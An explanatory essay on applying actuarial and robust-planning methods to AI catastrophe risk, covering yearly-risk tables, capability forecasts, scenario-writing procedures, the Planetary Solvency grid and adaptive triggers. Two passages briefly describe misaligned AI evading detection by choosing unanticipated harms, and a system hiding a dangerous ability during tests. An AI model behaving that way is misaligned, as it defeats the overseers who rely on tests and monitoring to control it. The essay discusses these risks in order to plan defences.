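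Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. To assign probabilities, an analyst needs events that can be described and do not overlap. Any estimate of total risk therefore leaves out the third group, and the analyst cannot tell how much risk is missing. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is about as bad as things can get, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

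### A yearly chance that no data can settle

Suppose analysts set those gaps aside and consider a single kind of catastrophe with the same chance of happening every year. The chance that it happens at least once is:

chance over *n* years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

| Yearly chance | Chance over 30 years | Chance over 75 years | Chance of four years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 7% | 99.6% |
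| 0.5% | 14% | 31% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 26% | 53% | 96.1% |

The calculation is simple, but the answer depends entirely on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and there is too little experience to estimate it. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe were very likely at all three rates. Someone who began by thinking the rates equally likely would now give them probabilities of about 34, 33 and 33 percent. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out 0.5 percent would take about 600.

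Even the small differences between these rates would matter a great deal to a regulator. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) explains that European insurers must hold enough capital to limit their chance of failing in any one year to 0.5 percent. Nuclear facilities must withstand hazards expected once in 10,000 years, or 0.01 percent a year. The rate in the middle row of the table would therefore meet the insurance standard but be 50 times too high for the nuclear one. A country can tolerate a 14 percent chance that a particular insurer will fail within 30 years, because other insurers can take over its customers.

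A constant rate is doubtful too. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every five years as AI becomes more capable and more common, the 30-year chance is 27 percent. If it starts at ten times that level, 1 percent, but halves every five years as people learn to make AI safer, the 30-year chance is 9 percent. Catastrophes may also come in clusters. Carpenter and colleagues use a constant rate in their model but acknowledge that one newly discovered weakness could lead to a run of attacks, and that damage to power grids and transport could disrupt financial markets.

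### How quickly the inputs change

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability.

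Someone who expected 6 points a year from June 2024 would have predicted a best score of 142 two years later. The actual best was about 162, so the forecast would have been about 20 points too low, as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The pace may have changed again since. According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, nearly 12 points above the best score in June. That is about twice the trend's pace, though the June score alone is uncertain by about three points either way. By comparison, the fall in American fertility that upset the trustees' projections took 17 years.

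Forecasts from people who follow the same evidence closely differ by a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks after Patel's forecast, in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

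Patel and Erdil forecast slightly different events, but a planner could hardly prepare for both timelines. Suppose a legislature gives a new regulator powers and a budget for 2027 to 2037. On Patel's view, the regulator will spend most of that decade dealing with systems that outperform every expert. On Erdil's median forecast, full automation will arrive only after the budget has run out, although Erdil's 20 percent chance is too large to ignore. A pension actuary would have a similar problem if nobody knew whether the baby boomers would start retiring in 2010 or 2020.

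### No common unit and no second attempt

Pension planners can weigh a cut in survivors' benefits against a higher retirement age because they can measure both as a share of taxable payroll. AI planners have to compare stolen money, deaths and the loss of people's ability to govern themselves. Governments put a money value on preventing a death when they decide which roads to make safer, but they have no agreed value for preventing a permanent loss of control.

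The missing value can determine which policy looks better. For example, one measure might prevent $10 billion of fraud, while another, at the same cost, might reduce the chance of losing control by 0.1 percentage points. If losing control counts as a $1 trillion loss, the second measure is worth $1 billion, less than the fraud measure. If it counts as a $100 trillion loss, the second measure is worth $100 billion, ten times as much as the fraud measure. More data on fraud or AI would not settle which value is right.

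Averages are also less useful when there is no second attempt. An insurer can lose money on one policy and make it back on the next thousand. Social Security survived decades in which its trustees underestimated life expectancy, and Congress can wait until 2034 to repair it, though contributions would then have to rise by about 0.65 percentage points more. But if a developer publishes the weights of a model that later turns out to be dangerous, no amount of money will retrieve the copies, so an AI planner may not be able to recover from even one such error.

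### When a forecast changes what happens

A warning can prevent the harm it describes. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 30 percent chance that criminals using AI will shut down a national power grid by 2030. The government pays for better defences, and the grid stays on. Nobody can tell whether 30 percent was too high or the defences worked, so the forecaster learns little that would improve the next estimate.

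The Social Security actuaries limit this problem by holding the law constant, and the AI Futures Project limits it by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. But the project's assumption doesn't cover how investors, rival companies or criminals will react.

Some of those reactions could make a forecast come true sooner. Investors who read that AI will match every expert by 2030 may pay for more data centres, and a company that thinks a rival is about to reach that level may cut its safety tests short. The strength of this effect is hard to know, because both would have reasons to hurry even without the forecast.

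Opponents may also use a forecast to choose their next move. Suppose attackers succeed in 10 percent of their attempts on hospitals and 6 percent of those on water companies, so the government expects them to attack hospitals. It strengthens hospital defences, which halves the success rate there to 5 percent. The attackers then switch to water companies, where they still succeed 6 percent of the time. The defences have helped, but less than the hospital figures suggest, and the forecast that attackers would target hospitals is now wrong.

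Carpenter and colleagues apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might avoid the harmful actions that people have described and prepared to detect, and instead try something nobody has imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private. That would weaken one of the best features of pension projections, which is that any outsider can read the assumptions and object to them.

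### Writing the missing scenarios

*Dark Speculation* is also an attempt to address the problem of the incomplete list. Its approach is based on a US Treasury exercise for terrorism insurance, in which insurers work out what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material across part of Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but insurers can estimate the claims because they know what they cover in that area.

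Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this for AI repeatedly:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, including points at which someone could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates the chance of the event and the losses it would cause.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have actually happened.
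4. The agency combines the imagined and observed risks into one estimate.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

Separating writers from underwriters matters because a vivid story can make an event seem likelier than it is. An underwriter who did not write the story is freer to conclude that the event's probability is close to zero. The procedure can therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as identify neglected risks.

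Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by not using the procedure:

missed yearly loss = (1 − share noticed anyway) × yearly chance × average loss

Suppose the underwriters give a scenario a 0.2 percent chance each year and an average loss of $50 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. An analyst who would have noticed 30 percent of this risk without help counts $30 million and misses $70 million.

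This calculation assumes the underwriters' estimate is correct. If their estimate of the yearly chance was ten times too high, the true figure would be $10 million, and the analyst who ignored most of the scenario would have been closer. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the loss estimates but assume these errors average out to zero. They consider exaggerated estimates separately and rely on sceptical underwriters to prevent them. Without a catastrophe to compare the estimates against, nobody would know whether the underwriters had been sceptical enough.

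The terrorism exercise is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because it mainly involves estimating losses. Probabilities are harder to estimate, both for terrorist attacks and for AI catastrophes. A scenario set on a particular street at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, so underwriters would have to define families of similar events that don't overlap and estimate the probability of each family.

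The stories could be useful even if the probabilities were poor. Hospital staff who read how an attack might unfold can check whether their backup systems would work. Carpenter and colleagues expect this kind of preparation to be one of the main benefits, although attackers might also learn from the stories. They propose testing the procedure by using it.

### Solvency for a planet

Actuaries have already tried to extend their methods to a global risk. *Planetary Solvency*, which Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries produced with the University of Exeter, treats the Earth as something like a pension scheme. In this analogy, the planet is solvent if it can keep supplying the food, water and stable climate that societies depend on, just as a pension scheme is solvent if it can keep paying pensions.

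Trust and colleagues use reverse stress testing, which means they start with an outcome people want to avoid and look for events that could cause it. In an ordinary stress test, they would start with a shock and estimate the damage. They place each risk on a grid with five levels of severity, from "limited" to "extreme", and six bands of likelihood, from under 1 percent to at least 90 percent. Decision-makers then compare each risk's position on the grid with the risk they are willing to accept, act if it is too high, and repeat the assessment every year. In the report's example, they rate warming of 2°C or more by 2050 as "catastrophic" and "highly likely".

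The grid has separate columns for economic losses, deaths, climate, nature and society, so it doesn't need a common unit. But the columns share the same labels, which implies that losses with the same label are comparable. A loss of 10 percent of global output and the deaths of 10 percent of humanity both count as "decimation", though few people would consider them equally bad.

Those labels caused the best-known misunderstanding of the report. The row for "extreme" risks contains 3°C of warming by 2050 and more than 4 billion deaths. David Armstrong McKay, a lecturer at the University of Sussex, shows in climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026) how campaigners presented this as a prediction. The activist Roger Hallam said that the British insurance sector expected 4 billion deaths at 3°C, and co-founded a campaign called 4 Billion Dead. The grid carried a note that it was "not a prediction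 or central scenario", and a co-author told Armstrong McKay that the death figures were not based on any specific scientific analysis.

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has since published a correction on its *Planetary Solvency* page. The page tells readers to read each column separately, because 3°C of warming and 4 billion deaths share only a severity label. It adds that the report did not plot a path for deaths because there was too little research to support one.

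Trust and colleagues cite a projection by a network of central banks that climate change could reduce global output by 15 percent by 2050. The projection relied on a study by researchers in Potsdam, who withdrew it in December 2025 after two published critiques (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). Eos reports that including five years of faulty economic data from Uzbekistan raised the study's projected loss by 2100 from about 23 percent to 62 percent.

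The retraction does not overturn the actuaries' main argument. They had cited the study partly to criticize it for omitting conflict, migration and abrupt changes such as the collapse of ice sheets. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research also says its revised analysis still finds damage greater than the cost of cutting emissions. But one country's records could almost triple an estimate in a field with long temperature records and well-tested physics, and AI risk has no equivalent of either.

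A more basic objection concerns the headline on the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries page, where the institute warns of a 50 percent loss of global output between 2070 and 2090. Trust and colleagues trace this figure to earlier work based on reverse stress testing, which starts from a disaster and looks for a route to it. This method can show that the disaster is possible, but not that we should expect it or when it would happen.

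They also recommend using the highest estimate of economic loss until evidence shows it is too high. That may be sensible when the highest credible estimate is a bad recession. For AI, the highest estimate is human extinction, and a planner who assumed it every time could not rank the measures that might prevent it.

### Does a published number do harm?

The 4 billion figure is good evidence that a number can spread without the warning that came with it. The same could easily happen to AI estimates. An analyst who considered yearly chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent equally likely could average the three results and report a 30-year risk of 14 percent. An analyst certain that the yearly chance was 0.5 percent would report the same figure, so readers could not tell which of the two knew more.

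Using words or bands instead of numbers only partly solves this. Touzet and colleagues describe Britain's National Risk Register, which uses a grid of likelihood and impact to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. On the *Planetary Solvency* grid, a 3 percent chance is "highly unlikely", while 14 and 26 percent are both "unlikely". The bands seem suitably imprecise, but they give two risks the same label when one is nearly double the other.

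Publishing no estimate also does harm, because people may treat a missing number as zero. The University of Exeter cites older economic modelling in which 3°C of warming causes damage equal to 2.1 percent of global output, and 6°C only 7.9 percent. The models left out sea-level rise, conflict and several other effects. The actuaries argue that such low figures encouraged complacency and delayed action. If so, leaving out the effects nobody could measure did at least as much harm as a bad guess would have.

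The most defensible course is to publish the table rather than the average. The table shows readers which input they need to argue about, and some conclusions hold in every row. For example, a safety measure that halves the yearly chance also roughly halves the 30-year chance, from 3 to 1.5 percent, from 14 to 7 percent or from 26 to 14 percent. Officials can therefore compare two safety measures without knowing the true yearly chance, but they would still need it to decide how much to spend on a measure.

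### Planning without agreed odds

Robust decision making avoids that dependence as far as it can. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it, analysts look for a plan that does tolerably well in many futures:

1. They agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the possible plans and the main uncertainties.
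2. They calculate how each plan performs in a large number of futures, without saying how likely any of them is.
3. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.
5. They show decision-makers what each plan would gain and give up.

Suppose a health ministry has to protect hospitals from cyberattacks that use AI. It can keep basic defences, install full defences now, or use a staged plan that starts with basic defences and installs the rest when attack tools improve. The invented figures below show the total cost of defences and damage over 10 years, in billions of dollars. A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan in the same future.

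| Plan | Tools spread slowly | Fast spread, two years' warning | Fast spread, six months' warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic defences | 1 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Full defences now | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Staged | 2 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| Staged, with equipment bought in advance | 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The staged plan works well unless the warning is shorter than the 18 months it takes to install the defences. Once analysts find this weakness, they can propose buying the equipment and training staff in advance, which cuts the installation time to six months. The improved plan always costs more than the cheapest one, but by no more than $2 billion. A real study would use a computer to test hundreds or thousands of futures.

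The method still requires judgement about which futures to include. If the ministry left out the future with six months' warning, the ordinary staged plan would look best, with a largest regret of only 1. This choice therefore partly replaces assigning probabilities to the futures. The analysts also need a believable model of how each plan would perform, and they can't test a plan against an attack nobody has imagined.

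Adaptive pathways add a timetable that depends on events. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a version for water management in 2013, and London's long-term flood plan works in a similar way. For the hospitals, the steps would be:

1. State the goal, for example that emergency departments stay open during an attack.
2. For each defence, estimate the point at which it would no longer be good enough.
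3. Map what could replace it, and check that today's choices do not rule out the replacements.
4. Choose a measurement to watch and a trigger that leaves enough time to act.
5. Monitor the measurement, switch when it reaches the trigger, and revise the map regularly.

The trigger has to allow for how long the next step takes:

trigger = failure point − yearly pace × years needed to act

Shortening the response to a risk can be more useful than improving the forecast. Suppose hacking ability rises in line with the Epoch index, and basic defences fail when attackers can use a model that scores 190. If a ministry needs 18 months to install full defences and the index rises by 14 points a year, it would have to start when the best model scores 169. That score is the trigger, and the best model has already passed it, with 174. If the ministry has bought the equipment and can finish in six months,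 the trigger is 183. Even if progress continues at 28 points a year, the trigger is 176, so the ministry would still have a little time.

Pathways depend on a measurement that changes before the harm occurs, while a response can still work. They offer much less protection if a system can hide a dangerous ability during tests, or if people lose control of it suddenly. Touzet and colleagues explain why it is difficult to give the firm guarantees for AI that industries such as nuclear power use. Engineers design a reactor from parts they understand, but a model's inner workings emerge from training, and its developers have no complete blueprint of them. Until researchers can offer comparable guarantees, planners who fear a catastrophe without warning would have to restrict AI systems before anything goes wrong, and accept the losses from those restrictions even if the danger never existed.
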